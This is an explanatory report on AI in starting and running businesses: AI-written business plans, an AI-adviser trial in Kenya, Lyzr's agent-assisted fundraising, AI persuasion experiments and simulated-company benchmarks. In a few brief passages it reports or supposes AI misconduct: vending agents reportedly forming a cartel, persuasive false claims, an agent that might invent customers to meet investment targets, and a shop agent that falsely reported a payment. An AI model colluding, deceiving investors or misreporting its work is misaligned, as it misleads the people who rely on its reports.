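Clarify's numbers are also inconsistent. It found GPT-4's decks about 105% more convincing overall (80 ÷ 39 ≈ 2.05), but 88% more convincing in finance, 73% in marketing and 70% in technology. A combined figure for those three industries has to fall between 70% and 88%. Either Clarify used different decks or questions for the overall result, or it made a mistake.

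Clarify doesn't report the number of decks, the prompts, how it found its respondents or a margin of error. It sells help with financing and asks anyone who shares the findings to link to its page, so it had a commercial reason to publish striking results. At most, the survey suggests that some readers liked slides from GPT-4. The accelerator experiment is much better evidence, and it found a far smaller advantage.

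### What happened to businesses that took AI advice

The only way to find out whether good-looking advice improves a business is for someone to act on it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

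The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, and surveyed them three times about their sales and profits. They then gave 322 owners an adviser based on GPT-4 and the other 318 a set of business training guides. The guides served as a placebo, since earlier research had found that people rarely use them. Owners wrote to the adviser on WhatsApp, which most Kenyans use, and received three to five suggestions for each question. The researchers had instructed the adviser to avoid costly ideas and to suit its advice to Kenyan businesses with limited resources.

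The researchers then surveyed everyone four more times over about two months and combined weekly and monthly sales and profits into one index. On average, the owners with the AI adviser scored 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The trial found no clear average benefit, although a small gain or a small loss is possible. Earlier experiments on narrower tasks, such as writing advertisements or answering customers, had found gains of up to about 0.40 standard deviations.

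The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses, which the researchers had planned in advance to compare. Among owners whose businesses had been below the median, those with the adviser did 0.09 standard deviations worse than those without it (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Among the stronger businesses, those with the adviser did 0.19 standard deviations better, but the interval included zero (−0.02 to 0.38). The working paper translates these effects into a loss of about 8% and a gain of about 15%. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published later, reports a loss of nearly 10% and says that stronger businesses "may have benefited by over 15%".

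The "may" is important because the evidence for the 15% gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss. It is also weaker than the evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently, with an estimated gap of 0.27 standard deviations (p = 0.013). *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, which the researchers wrote for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states the gain as fact.

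Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, about two dozen suggestions each on average. The difference seems to lie in which suggestions they carried out. Asked what they had changed, 39% of the weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 points higher among those with it. The stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. One started renting out gaming accessories in his internet café, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. This part of the analysis was exploratory and relies on the owners' own descriptions, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

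Ruth's figures show how advice that sounds sensible can do harm. Suppose an AI suggests a 20% discount on her $15 monthly price to attract more restaurants. After running costs, she would keep $9 a month from each sensor instead of $12, so she would need about 3,333 working sensors to break even instead of 2,500. The discount pays off only if it brings in a third more customers, which she can't learn from the suggestion.

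The two studies found different results for weaker participants, but they also involved different tasks. GPT-3.5's plans improved most on the plans weaker applicants had written, while weaker businesses in Kenya did worse with AI advice. A weak applicant can submit the AI's text unchanged and get a better rating, whereas a struggling shopkeeper has to choose among twenty suggestions, some of them bad for that shop, and then live with the results.

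The trial lasted only a few months, relied on self-reported income and tested a 2023 model that knew only what owners typed into a chat. It also tested advice to existing small businesses, not whole plans for new ones. The researchers suggest that an adviser with access to a company's accounts could filter out advice that doesn't fit. A newer model might do that well. An agent running a company by itself would also have to choose which advice to follow, and simulations are one way to test how well it does so.

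### What a reader can check

A reader can settle some parts of Ruth's plan at a desk. Other parts depend on things that haven't happened yet.

| Part of the plan | What a person or a model can check | What Ruth has to find out by trying |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether the sections are complete and agree with each other | Almost nothing |
| Arithmetic | Whether the totals follow from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions were right |
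| Market | The number of restaurants and rivals' prices | How many owners care enough to pay |
| Costs | Whether a supplier's quote supports the $40 per sensor | Breakages, returns and delays |
| Demand | Whether the paid trials happened | Whether restaurants renew after the novelty wears off |
| Team | Previous jobs and references | How the team copes when the batteries fail |

Suppose Ruth plans to install 100 new sensors a month and expects restaurants to cancel 2% of the working sensors each month. The number in use levels off at 5,000, because the 100 new sensors then only replace the 100 cancelled ones. That is twice what she needs to cover her salaries, rent and software. If the cancellation rate is 6%, the number levels off at about 1,667, and she never covers those expenses. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and both rates look reasonable on the page. A language model could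 write a confident paragraph in support of either rate.

The raters of the accelerator plans were in this position. They gave GPT-3.5 its joint-largest lead on the execution plan, which only describes what a company intends to do. Investors seem aware of the problem, since they put so much weight on the team.

AI may be more useful for finding the guesses in a plan than for writing them up. In a demonstration by Csaszar and colleagues, GPT-4 produced 15 objections to a plan for a new business school, including the risk that a curriculum built on current trends would soon be out of date. A similar list for Ruth's plan would probably include the cancellation rate. She could then lend sensors to ten restaurants for the winter before ordering 2,500.

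AI can also make such trials cheaper, at least for software. Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between AI improving existing digital ventures and AI making it viable to pursue ideas that were previously too expensive. The second effect could help founders even if AI did not improve their plans. A founder who can build a working website in a weekend can measure demand directly and spend less of the plan arguing that it exists.

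### When AI writes the plan and AI grades it

Investors have begun to use AI as well. *AI Gatekeepers Will Make or Break Tech CEO Invest Pitch Opportunities* (2025), from the research and consulting firm Gartner, says that AI now reviews pitch decks for investors and calls getting past it a critical skill for technology CEOs. Ruth's AI could therefore write a plan that another copy of the same model grades.

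If one copy of a model writes a business plan and another grades it, the two would tend to make the same mistakes. A model that treats a 2% cancellation rate as normal when writing the plan will probably do the same when grading it. A human reader who once sold equipment to restaurants might spot the error. The grader may also give higher grades to prose that resembles its own.

Ruth can exploit the grader without meaning to. Suppose she asks for 20 versions of her plan, all with the same restaurants, costs and team, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores vary only because of wording and chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of the 20 will score, on average, about 7.5 points above the typical version. Every founder can do this for a few dollars, so high scores would become common and investors would learn less from them.

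The 0.52 correlation between the AI's scores and investors' scores comes from plans that entrants had written for human judges. Once founders write for the software, the plans will be different, and somebody would have to measure the AI's accuracy again to know whether its grading still works.

Using a different model to grade might reduce the preference for familiar prose, but models trained on similar text can share the same wrong assumptions. Evidence that the writer can't produce by writing, such as bank records of restaurants paying for a second year, protects investors better. This evidence matters more now that anyone can have a fluent plan, which used to show at least that the founder had put in some effort.

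A researcher could also test a model grader by having it score old applications and checking whether the companies with higher scores lasted longer. The accelerator's 309 applicants from 2021 and 2022 could be used for this, since most have by now either survived or closed. It would make sense to compare accepted companies only with each other, because they all received money and mentoring. The model's training data would have to end before the companies' outcomes were known, or it might include them.

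## Can AI raise money from investors?

AI agents already help raise capital, mostly by answering investors' questions and preparing documents. In July 2026 Lyzr, a startup that sells software for building AI agents, said its own agent had done much of the work on a $100 million funding round, though people still negotiated the deal.

### Lyzr's $100 million round

The round was Lyzr's Series B, which normally follows a seed round and a Series A. Bloomberg reported on 9 July that investors had expressed about $400 million of interest, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Lyzr reportedly raising $100M at $500M valuation* (2026). The deal would value Lyzr at $500 million, double its March valuation. The new investors would own 16.7% of the company if the $500 million is a pre-money valuation, or 20% if it is post-money.

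Lyzr called the agent SivaClaw, after its co-founder Siva Surendira, and gave it information about the company's finances, team and product. *Lyzr Used Its Own AI Agent to Raise $100 Million* (Ellison, 2026) describes a model with written instructions on tone and limits, a searchable store of company documents, and live connections to Lyzr's payment, customer and shareholder records. The site that published the article calls its writers "minds", and the article may be machine-written, so these details are less certain than the rest.

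Lyzr says the agent fielded questions from more than 130 investors. SiliconANGLE calls these inbound queries, which suggests that investors were coming to Lyzr. Chowdhry (2026) writes in *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B After Its Own AI Agent* that the agent also managed the early outreach. For an unknown founder like Ruth, with her fridge sensors, getting a stranger to reply is harder than answering investors' questions, since few deals begin with a founder contacting the firm.

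The agent also helped draft dozens of investment memos, which someone at a fund normally writes to persuade colleagues to back a company. If a junior investor pasted in text from Ruth's agent, the fund's partners would be reading the company's own pitch under a colleague's name.

While investors looked through Lyzr's slides, the agent recorded which ones they spent the most time on. Fry (2026), in *AI Is No Longer Just Building Companies*, says this helped the founders see what caused interest or confusion. The timings alone can't distinguish between the two, since an investor might spend four minutes on a slide about costs because they are impressively low or because they don't add up. Fry adds that Lyzr also used the agent to help identify the investors who would suit it best.

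The $400 million of interest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an investor who expresses interest doesn't have to pay. Investors also have a reason to ask for more shares than they want when a round is popular. Suppose 20 investors each want $5 million of shares but expect to get only a quarter of what they ask for. If each asks for $20 million, the company can report $400 million of interest in a $100 million round, although the investors only want $100 million of shares in total. The $400 million is also Lyzr's own figure, and Ellison notes that nobody has independently verified it.

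Reports disagree about whether the round closed. On 9 July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round* that Lyzr described the round as on track. Two days later Chowdhry wrote that it had closed, and on 15 July Fry wrote that Lyzr had "recently raised" the money. But the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that the round had not officially closed. Both Inc. Russia and Ellison said Lyzr had not named a lead investor, who usually negotiates the terms for the other investors.

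The confusion may come from Lyzr's LinkedIn announcement, which Chowdhry quotes: "SivaClaw did not close the round either. People did." This sounds as if the round had closed, but the quoted passage gives no closing date and names no investors. No later announcement seems to have settled whether it had closed by early October, so the $100 million is best treated as unconfirmed.

The accounts agree much more closely that people did the final work. Inc. Russia reports that people handled the last discussions, the terms and the paperwork. According to Ellison, Surendira and his co-founder Anirudh Narayan held the closing conversations. Surendira said of the agent, "It just sped up our fundraising process."

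Ellison puts the time saved at 180 hours of repetitive questions and answers. That is about four and a half working weeks, or 83 minutes for each of the 130 investors, which would help a small team. Ellison also says the round took eight weeks instead of the usual five or six months, but a company with four times as much investor interest as it needs would probably raise money quickly anyway.

### Can investors rely on the company's own agent?

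Jeff Barnes, who runs an investor network, objected to investors getting most of their facts from the company's own AI. "The entire premise of due diligence is independence," he wrote, in a passage that Ellison quotes.

Founders like Ruth aren't independent either, because they want the investor's money. Investors check a founder's answers by phoning customers and reading contracts, and they can do the same when an agent answers. An agent that reads revenue directly from payment records might even make fewer mistakes than a tired founder working from memory.

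Barnes's objection is strongest when an investor treats a quick, fluent answer as a completed check. The company decides which records the agent can access and what it should emphasise. If Lyzr's agent reported that 95% of customers renewed, an investor would still need to know whether that figure excluded customers on free trials. Asking the agent more questions wouldn't reveal customers Lyzr had left out of its records.

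Lyzr also had an advantage that most companies lack. The agent was an example of what Lyzr sells, so investors learned something about the product from the agent's answers. If Ruth used the same agent, an investor could ask it 50 questions without learning whether her sensor works in a cold kitchen. The story was also good advertising for Lyzr, so the company had a reason to exaggerate the agent's role.

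### Lyzr's earlier rounds

Lyzr had already tried this with its Series A in 2025. In a press release that appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Lyzr Flips the Script on Funding*, the company invited investors to begin due diligence by talking to an agent called Agent Sam. It reported 60 paying customers and $1.5 million in annual recurring revenue (what its current subscriptions would bring in over a year), and also said it served over 400 clients. Both customer counts could be true if most clients paid nothing, but an investor would want to ask about the difference.

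Ahmed claimed in *How We Got 20+ VC Intros in a Holiday Week (with AI)* that, within days, more than 20 venture capital investors expressed interest in leading or co-leading the round. A round normally has only one or two lead investors, so most of them could not have led it.

Lyzr's *How We Built Agent Sam to Raise $15M Series A Funding* (2025), published in July, called the agent the key to raising $15 million, but the round Lyzr announced in October was for $8 million. The marketing team may have presented a $15 million target as money already raised, which is another reason to wait for confirmation of the $100 million.

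Entrepreneur India reports that the venture capital firm Rocketship.vc led the $8 million round and that the consulting company Accenture took part. In *No pitch decks. No investor calls*, Vishwakarma credits Agent Sam with much of the groundwork, which is less than the headline implies. Dina writes that the agent answered investors' questions and automated the early outreach before people took over.

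Lyzr raised another $14.5 million in March 2026, in a round led by Accenture. Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026) says the valuation was five times October's, which implies about $50 million in October. Accenture was already a shareholder, and Lyzr's 2025 press release had listed it as a client. Accenture could judge Lyzr by using its software and watching its accounts, so it needed an agent's answers much less than a new investor would.

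### How autonomous was the agent?

The table compares the steps of the Series B with the four levels of autonomy, from an AI that only drafts (level 1) to a process that involves no people (level 4).

| Step | What the agent did | What people did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first questions | Dealt with more than 130 investors | Joined the later talks | Up to 3 |
| Write investment memos | Helped draft dozens | Probably checked and sent them | 1 or 2 |
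| Study investors' reactions | Timed how long they spent on each slide | Adjusted the pitch | 1 |
| Choose among investors | Helped compare them | Made the choice | 1 |
| Negotiate and sign | Nothing reported | Everything | None |

The question-answering might reach level 3, in which a person steps in only when the agent fails, if nobody at Lyzr checked the answers before investors saw them. Whether anyone did is unclear from Lyzr's public claims. The round as a whole was well below level 3, because Lyzr's staff took over the later talks whether or not the agent had failed, and they made the decisions that committed the company.

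In the Series A, the agent again took part in the early conversations and people finished the deal. The round was about twelve times larger than the earlier one, at $100 million compared with $8 million, but the agent's role grew much less. It answered about four times as many investors, if Ellison is right that the earlier version dealt with just over 30, and it took on some new tasks such as tracking slides. Raising a larger round doesn't require more autonomy if the agent stops at the same point.

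### Feltsense's AI founders

Feltsense (2026), an American startup, announced in February that it had raised $5.1 million in seed funding to build "fully autonomous founders". Its AI agents would find business ideas, build the products and win customers without human help. Feltsense would own the resulting companies, but the agents could raise outside capital by giving investors shares in those companies.

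An agent that completed such a deal by itself would reach level 4, at least for that funding round. Feltsense's announcement describes plans, and doesn't name any company founded by an agent or any outsider who has bought shares in one. The completed deal was Feltsense's own $5.1 million round. Its investors, led by the venture capital firm Draper Associates, bought into a company with a human chief executive, Marik Hazan, who had previously launched an investment firm. Feltsense said it would spend the money mainly on product development and hiring.

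Hazan's company hopes to run tens of thousands of agents and pursue opportunities too small for human founders. A business that earns $2,000 a year isn't worth a year of Ruth's time, but it might be worth running if an agent can do it for $500. But the agents would have to earn money quickly. If each cost $10 a day to run, 10,000 of them would cost $100,000 a day and use up the $5.1 million in 51 days.

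Very small companies are also a poor match for outside investors. The early-stage firms in the venture capital survey spent 81 hours on due diligence per deal. At $100 an hour, that costs $8,100, far more than a company earning $2,000 a year could justify. Investors would spend less by checking Feltsense once and buying a share of the whole fleet, as its seed investors have effectively done.

Anyone who did buy into a single company would also risk getting a weak one. Suppose Feltsense runs 1,000 companies, 50 of them are doing well, and only Feltsense can see every company's sales. It has an incentive to keep the good companies and sell shares in the others, and investors who realise this will offer low prices for all of them. Feltsense could avoid the problem by offering investors the same percentage of every company, or by letting outsiders see the results of all the companies.

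### Can AI out-persuade professional fundraisers?

Persuading people is one part of fundraising that researchers have tested directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people from an online survey panel held 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral, and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

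In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, still changed people's opinions more than any of the human groups did.

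| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | Two 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The topics a week in advance | 5.9 |

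Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

The AI's main advantage was probably the amount of information it could give. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under those limits, compared with 37 at full length and speed.

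Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. An investor who relied on a chat with Ruth's agent could likewise be persuaded by false claims without suspecting them, which is a good reason to check the agent's answers against contracts and bank records.

The fourth experiment involved real money. Hackenburg and colleagues paid £140 an hour to 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

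People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those who had a neutral conversation, while people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The direct comparison is more precise, with the AI raising 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

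Across all 1,528 people who talked with the AI, its advantage over the canvassers adds up to about £225.

### Why a donation isn't an investment

A participant who gives away 40 pence of a bonus loses money that the researchers supplied a few minutes earlier. An investor who puts $1 million into Ruth's company could lose other people's money, and will have to explain the decision to them. The investor also expects to get the money back with a profit, while donors to Save the Children only have to believe that the charity will use their money well.

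Most British donors would already have known the charity. The persuader had to make a case for giving to it, but donors did not have to trust the persuader with their money. Investors in a funding round have to trust the company's managers to spend their money sensibly for years. If an agent runs the company, a persuasive conversation with it gives investors only a small part of the evidence they need.

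Investors also take longer to decide. Early-stage investors in the venture capital survey took 73 days to close a deal, while participants in the donation study chose immediately after a conversation that typically lasted 10 minutes. Over 73 days, an investor's enthusiasm could fade and a sceptical partner could object. About four and a half months after the donation conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. The effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points right after talking with the AI to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later.

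Founders also compete for investment, whereas each participant heard from one persuader about one charity. A venture capital firm looks at roughly 100 companies for every investment it makes. If only one founder has a very persuasive agent, that founder may get more meetings. If all 100 founders use the same agent, they may all sound more convincing, but the firm will still invest in only one of them.

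The study is better evidence about the early stages of fundraising, when investors ask detailed questions about costs, customers and rivals, often in writing. An AI that can quickly give a lot of relevant information should do well at this stage. Lyzr gave its agent this same part of the job.

People have also given money when they knew an AI was involved. The AI Village is a public experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer, work together while spectators watch. In 2025 its agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Unlike the participants in the persuasion study, these donors gave their own money. But the agents were a novelty, so some donors may have wanted to support the experiment as much as the charity. Donors also didn't have to trust the agents to spend the money, because it went to established charities.

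Marc Andreessen's $50,000 gift to the chatbot Truth Terminal was a grant, though it looks more like an investment because he funds companies for a living. He received no shares and had no claim on what the chatbot later earned. He could decide that the project was amusing enough to be worth the money without working out whether it would ever make a profit.

### What investors buy besides the idea

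Investors care so much about the team because they are paying for several years of future work. They look at what the founders have done, what they could lose if they mislead anyone, and whether they will keep going when the business gets difficult.

Ruth has managed a restaurant, and an investor can phone her former employer. Investors could eventually learn much more from an agent's record. A human founder may have started one or two companies before, but a developer could run copies of an agent in 1,000 small businesses and publish all the results. If 300 were profitable after a year, investors would know the agent's success rate in that kind of business to within about three percentage points.

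The record would apply only to that model and harness, though. If the developer switched to a newer model, the agent might do better on average but make new mistakes. Investors would also need to see the failures, not only the successes the developer chose to advertise.

Many investors rely on someone they know to vouch for a founder, and AI companies are trying to fill this role. *Would You Trust AI To Help Raise Your Round?* (Konrad, 2026) describes Boardy, a chatbot that introduces founders to investors and promised to help 100 founders raise money by the end of the year. An introduction from a friend is valuable partly because the friend will be embarrassed if the founder turns out to be dishonest. A chatbot would have to earn investors' trust by repeatedly introducing good founders and turning down the others.

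Accountability is harder for an agent to provide. If Ruth tells an investor that ten restaurants have paid for the sensor when only four have, she could lose her company and her reputation, and she might be sued. An agent has no savings or career, so these threats don't affect it in the same way, and the law on selling shares puts its duties on people and companies. The agent's owner could, for example, deposit $100,000 with a third party, to be paid to investors if the agent's sales figures prove false, so that investors could rely on that money instead of the agent's honesty.

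Founders also have to keep working when things go badly. Investors often require them to earn their shares over about four years, an arrangement called vesting. If Ruth's 8 million shares vest evenly over that period and she leaves after one year, she keeps only 2 million. This gives her a strong reason to stay and fix the batteries.

An agent won't leave for a better job and can work through the night, so in that sense it could be more reliable than Ruth. But its owner might stop paying for the computing, or the company that supplies the model might withdraw it. Vesting shares in the agent's name wouldn't prevent either. The investor would need a contract with the owner to keep the agent running, and probably permission to move the business to another model.

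Investors don't have to trust an agent as much if they pay in stages. Suppose an investor agrees to put $1 million into an agent's sensor company, but pays $200,000 upfront and the remaining $800,000 only once restaurants are paying for 500 sensors. If 30% of such companies reach that target, the investor pays an average of $440,000 per company ($200,000 + 0.3 × $800,000) and loses at most $200,000 on each company that misses it. The investor would have to check bank records and talk to the restaurants to confirm the sales, because an agent might appear to reach the target by giving sensors away or inventing customers.

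## How well do AI agents run simulated companies?

Once a founder like Ruth has an investor's money, somebody has to order parts, set prices, answer complaints and keep the bank balance above zero. Researchers use simulated companies to test whether AI agents can do this work. These are software environments where an agent makes business decisions and is scored on the money it ends with. A simulated year with a leading model can cost about $100 to $800 in computing, so researchers can run it several times and give every model the same start, which they can't do with a real company.

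The best agents now make money fairly reliably from a simulated vending machine. They do worse in simulations with more decisions and slower feedback, and in two of those, a simple program with fixed rules earned more than every agent.

### A year with one vending machine

The simulation with the longest public record of scores comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents and also has them run real shops. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

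The agent repeats the same cycle all year:

1. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them about products and prices. New emails arrive overnight.
2. It bargains, pays and waits for the goods to reach its storage room.
3. It moves goods from storage into the machine.
4. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments arrive within a day, but the agent has to collect the cash from the machine.
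5. It checks what sold and orders more.

Doing all of these steps for a year is difficult, even though no single step is. It takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The harness gives the agent tools for notes and reminders so it can keep track of which supplier was cheap and which order is late.

Dishonest suppliers may quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and deliver another. Honest suppliers also start high and expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how an older model, GPT-5.1, paid a supplier that turned out to have closed. The model also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6, which left little room for profit.

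Bargaining matters far more than the daily fee for the location. If the machine sells 30 sodas a day, an agent that pays $1.35 a can instead of $1.00 spends an extra $10.50 a day, or about $3,800 over the year, while the fee adds up to $730.

The score is the bank balance on the last day, and unsold stock does not count. Andon Labs' public leaderboard shows each model's average score over five runs.

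### The best scores and the $63,000 estimate

| Model | When it led | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

The best score tripled in a year. The figure for Gemini 4 Carbon comes second-hand from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article about a post by Andon Labs. Gemini leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, less than the $1,074 margin of error the leaderboard gives for Astra alone, so a few more runs could easily reverse the order.

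Turning $500 into $16,484 is a 33-fold return, far above the tenfold return in Suleyman's test. But a vending machine needs little starting money, so the multiple makes a business with a profit of about $44 a day sound better than it is.

The score also leaves out the computing bill. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a year costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428. Subtracting that bill and the original $500 leaves Astra with a profit of $14,205 and GPT-6 Sol with $13,824, which narrows the gap between them from $1,087 to $381.

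Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, writes that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 by Andon Labs' estimate. This figure is a calculation, not the score of a person who played the simulation. Andon Labs calculated that a "good" strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, which comes to $62,212, or $62,712 with the starting money. The remaining 63 days presumably allow for finding suppliers and learning what sells.

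Gemini 4 Carbon's score is about 26% of that estimate, but the percentage depends heavily on the assumption that a good operator could make $206 a day. If a good operator could make only half that, the target would be about $31,600 and the best agent would already be past 50%. Finding out which figure is closer would require having a few shopkeepers run the business with the same suppliers for a simulated year.

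### Companies with slower feedback

An agent that charges too much for soda sees its sales fall the next day, but some mistakes take longer to show. If Ruth neglects customer support in spring, she might not lose the restaurants until they decide whether to renew in winter. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) was designed to simulate these slower consequences. It gave 12 models $200,000 each to run a small simulated technology firm for a year.

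The firm earns money by completing contracts. The agent chooses which contracts to accept, assigns employees to them and pays salaries, which rise with every completed contract. Roughly a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, they add so much work that the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. If the firm misses the deadline, it receives no fee and pays a penalty of 35% of the fee, so a late $40,000 contract costs it $14,000 plus wages.

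The agent is never told which clients are dishonest and has to work it out from repeated failures. The harness also deletes everything older than the last 20 turns, except a page of notes that the agent writes for itself, so the agent soon loses a bad client's name unless it writes it down.

Only three of the 12 models consistently ended with more money than they started with, and seven lost money on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average final balance, $1.27 million, and the Chinese model GLM-5 reached $1.21 million for about an eleventh of the computing cost. The successful agents picked one or two clients early and kept working for them, because trust between a client and the firm reduces the work on later contracts by up to half. Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies, and in about two-thirds of the runs the agent's notes contained no list of clients to avoid.

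*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates something closer to a startup. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and has 500 days to run a company that sells software subscriptions. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and customer support, and negotiates with large clients. It can also write programs to analyse the company's records.

Each simulated customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they will accept at its price. The agent can't see these minimums and has to infer them from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. Competitors raise customers' expectations from time to time, so a product can lose customers even if its quality hasn't dropped.

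Most of the models often went bankrupt before the 500 days were over. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best runs, but Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and found that even these models did not make a profit consistently. Picking the best of three runs overstates a model's ability, just as picking the winners among 1,000 agents makes them look skilful. Opus 4.8 built up a larger group of customers than Fable 5 early on, then lost all of them partway through. Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run and held on to a smaller group.

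Every model did worse than a rule-based program that used no AI. The people who wrote that program also built the simulated market, so they probably knew more about what works in it than an agent new to it would. Even so, a fixed set of rules can earn a profit in this market, so it can't be impossibly hard.

### How agents compare with people

In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents and three people who had never run an online shop each ran a simulated one. Each started with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit. They could list up to 50 products at a time, chosen from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site owned by Alibaba. Simulated demand followed a year of real orders.

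The shop holds no stock, so it buys each product from a supplier as soon as a customer orders it. The customer's payment arrives only after delivery. A product that suddenly becomes popular can therefore use up all the shop's cash before any customer has paid for it.

The three people ended with ¥217,610 on average. The best combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max in a harness called Hermes, ended with ¥59,460, or 27.3% of that. In a simpler harness, the same model ended with ¥20,660, less than the ¥24,480 that a program with fixed rules earned. Hermes, which added tools for planning, memory and writing code, nearly tripled the model's result. Across both harnesses, ten of the 16 combinations beat the program.

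Three people are a very small sample, and one unusually good player could have raised their average. But they were beginners, so expertise can't explain much of the gap. Effort may explain more. The people used the shop's tools about 8,300 times over the year, compared with about 1,400 for the best AI combination, and they handled nearly five times as many orders. But GPT-5.6 Sol, in the simpler harness, used the tools almost as often as the people did and still ended with only ¥40,890.

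Agents appeared to do better in a simulation with more starting money. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each (roughly $14,000) and a year to run up to four online shops. The agents bargained with suppliers, about a quarter of whom were dishonest, and dealt with returns, festivals and natural disasters. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average of ¥1,431,425 over five runs.

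The fourteenfold return is higher than the tenfold return in Suleyman's test, but the customers were simulated and the agent had a full year. Fan and colleagues compare the models only with each other, so we can't tell from this result how well a person would have done.

The averages don't show how many companies failed. Three models ended with less money than they started with, and ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average, ¥702,000, but two of its five companies collapsed on day 17 after spending all their money before any sales revenue arrived.

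Alibaba employees worked on both studies. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, one of which came first in MerchantBench. Both teams have published their code, so other researchers can check the results.

### Running a shop through staff

In these simulations the agent can look up its sales and cash directly, whereas a restaurant manager depends on what the staff tell her. *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small general store in Delhi run by four separate agents, all using the same model, who work as manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper. The manager makes the decisions and can look up the shop's cash, stock and net worth, but it can learn what happened during the day only from the other three agents.

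In a simulated month of running a shop, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, earned an average of Rs 13,683, about an eighth of the Rs 103,434 that a program with fixed rules earned. A shop with no manager lost Rs 114,995, mostly because rent, wages and electricity continued. Two models did worse, including gpt-oss-20b, which lost Rs 193,411 because it kept paying for goods it couldn't sell.

The two better models always reported the day's sales correctly. The cashier's report was wrong on 6% of days with gpt-oss-20b and on 27% with the smallest model. Once, a helper told the manager about a Rs 10,000 payment that none of the four agents had a tool to make, and the bookkeeper contradicted the claim the same night. A manager who believed the helper would have made the next day's decisions using the wrong cash figure.

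Each supplier in this simulation also reads only one language and refuses emails in any other. Gemma 4, the second-best model, used the wrong language in 42% of its emails to Hindi-speaking suppliers, but never in its emails to English-speaking ones.

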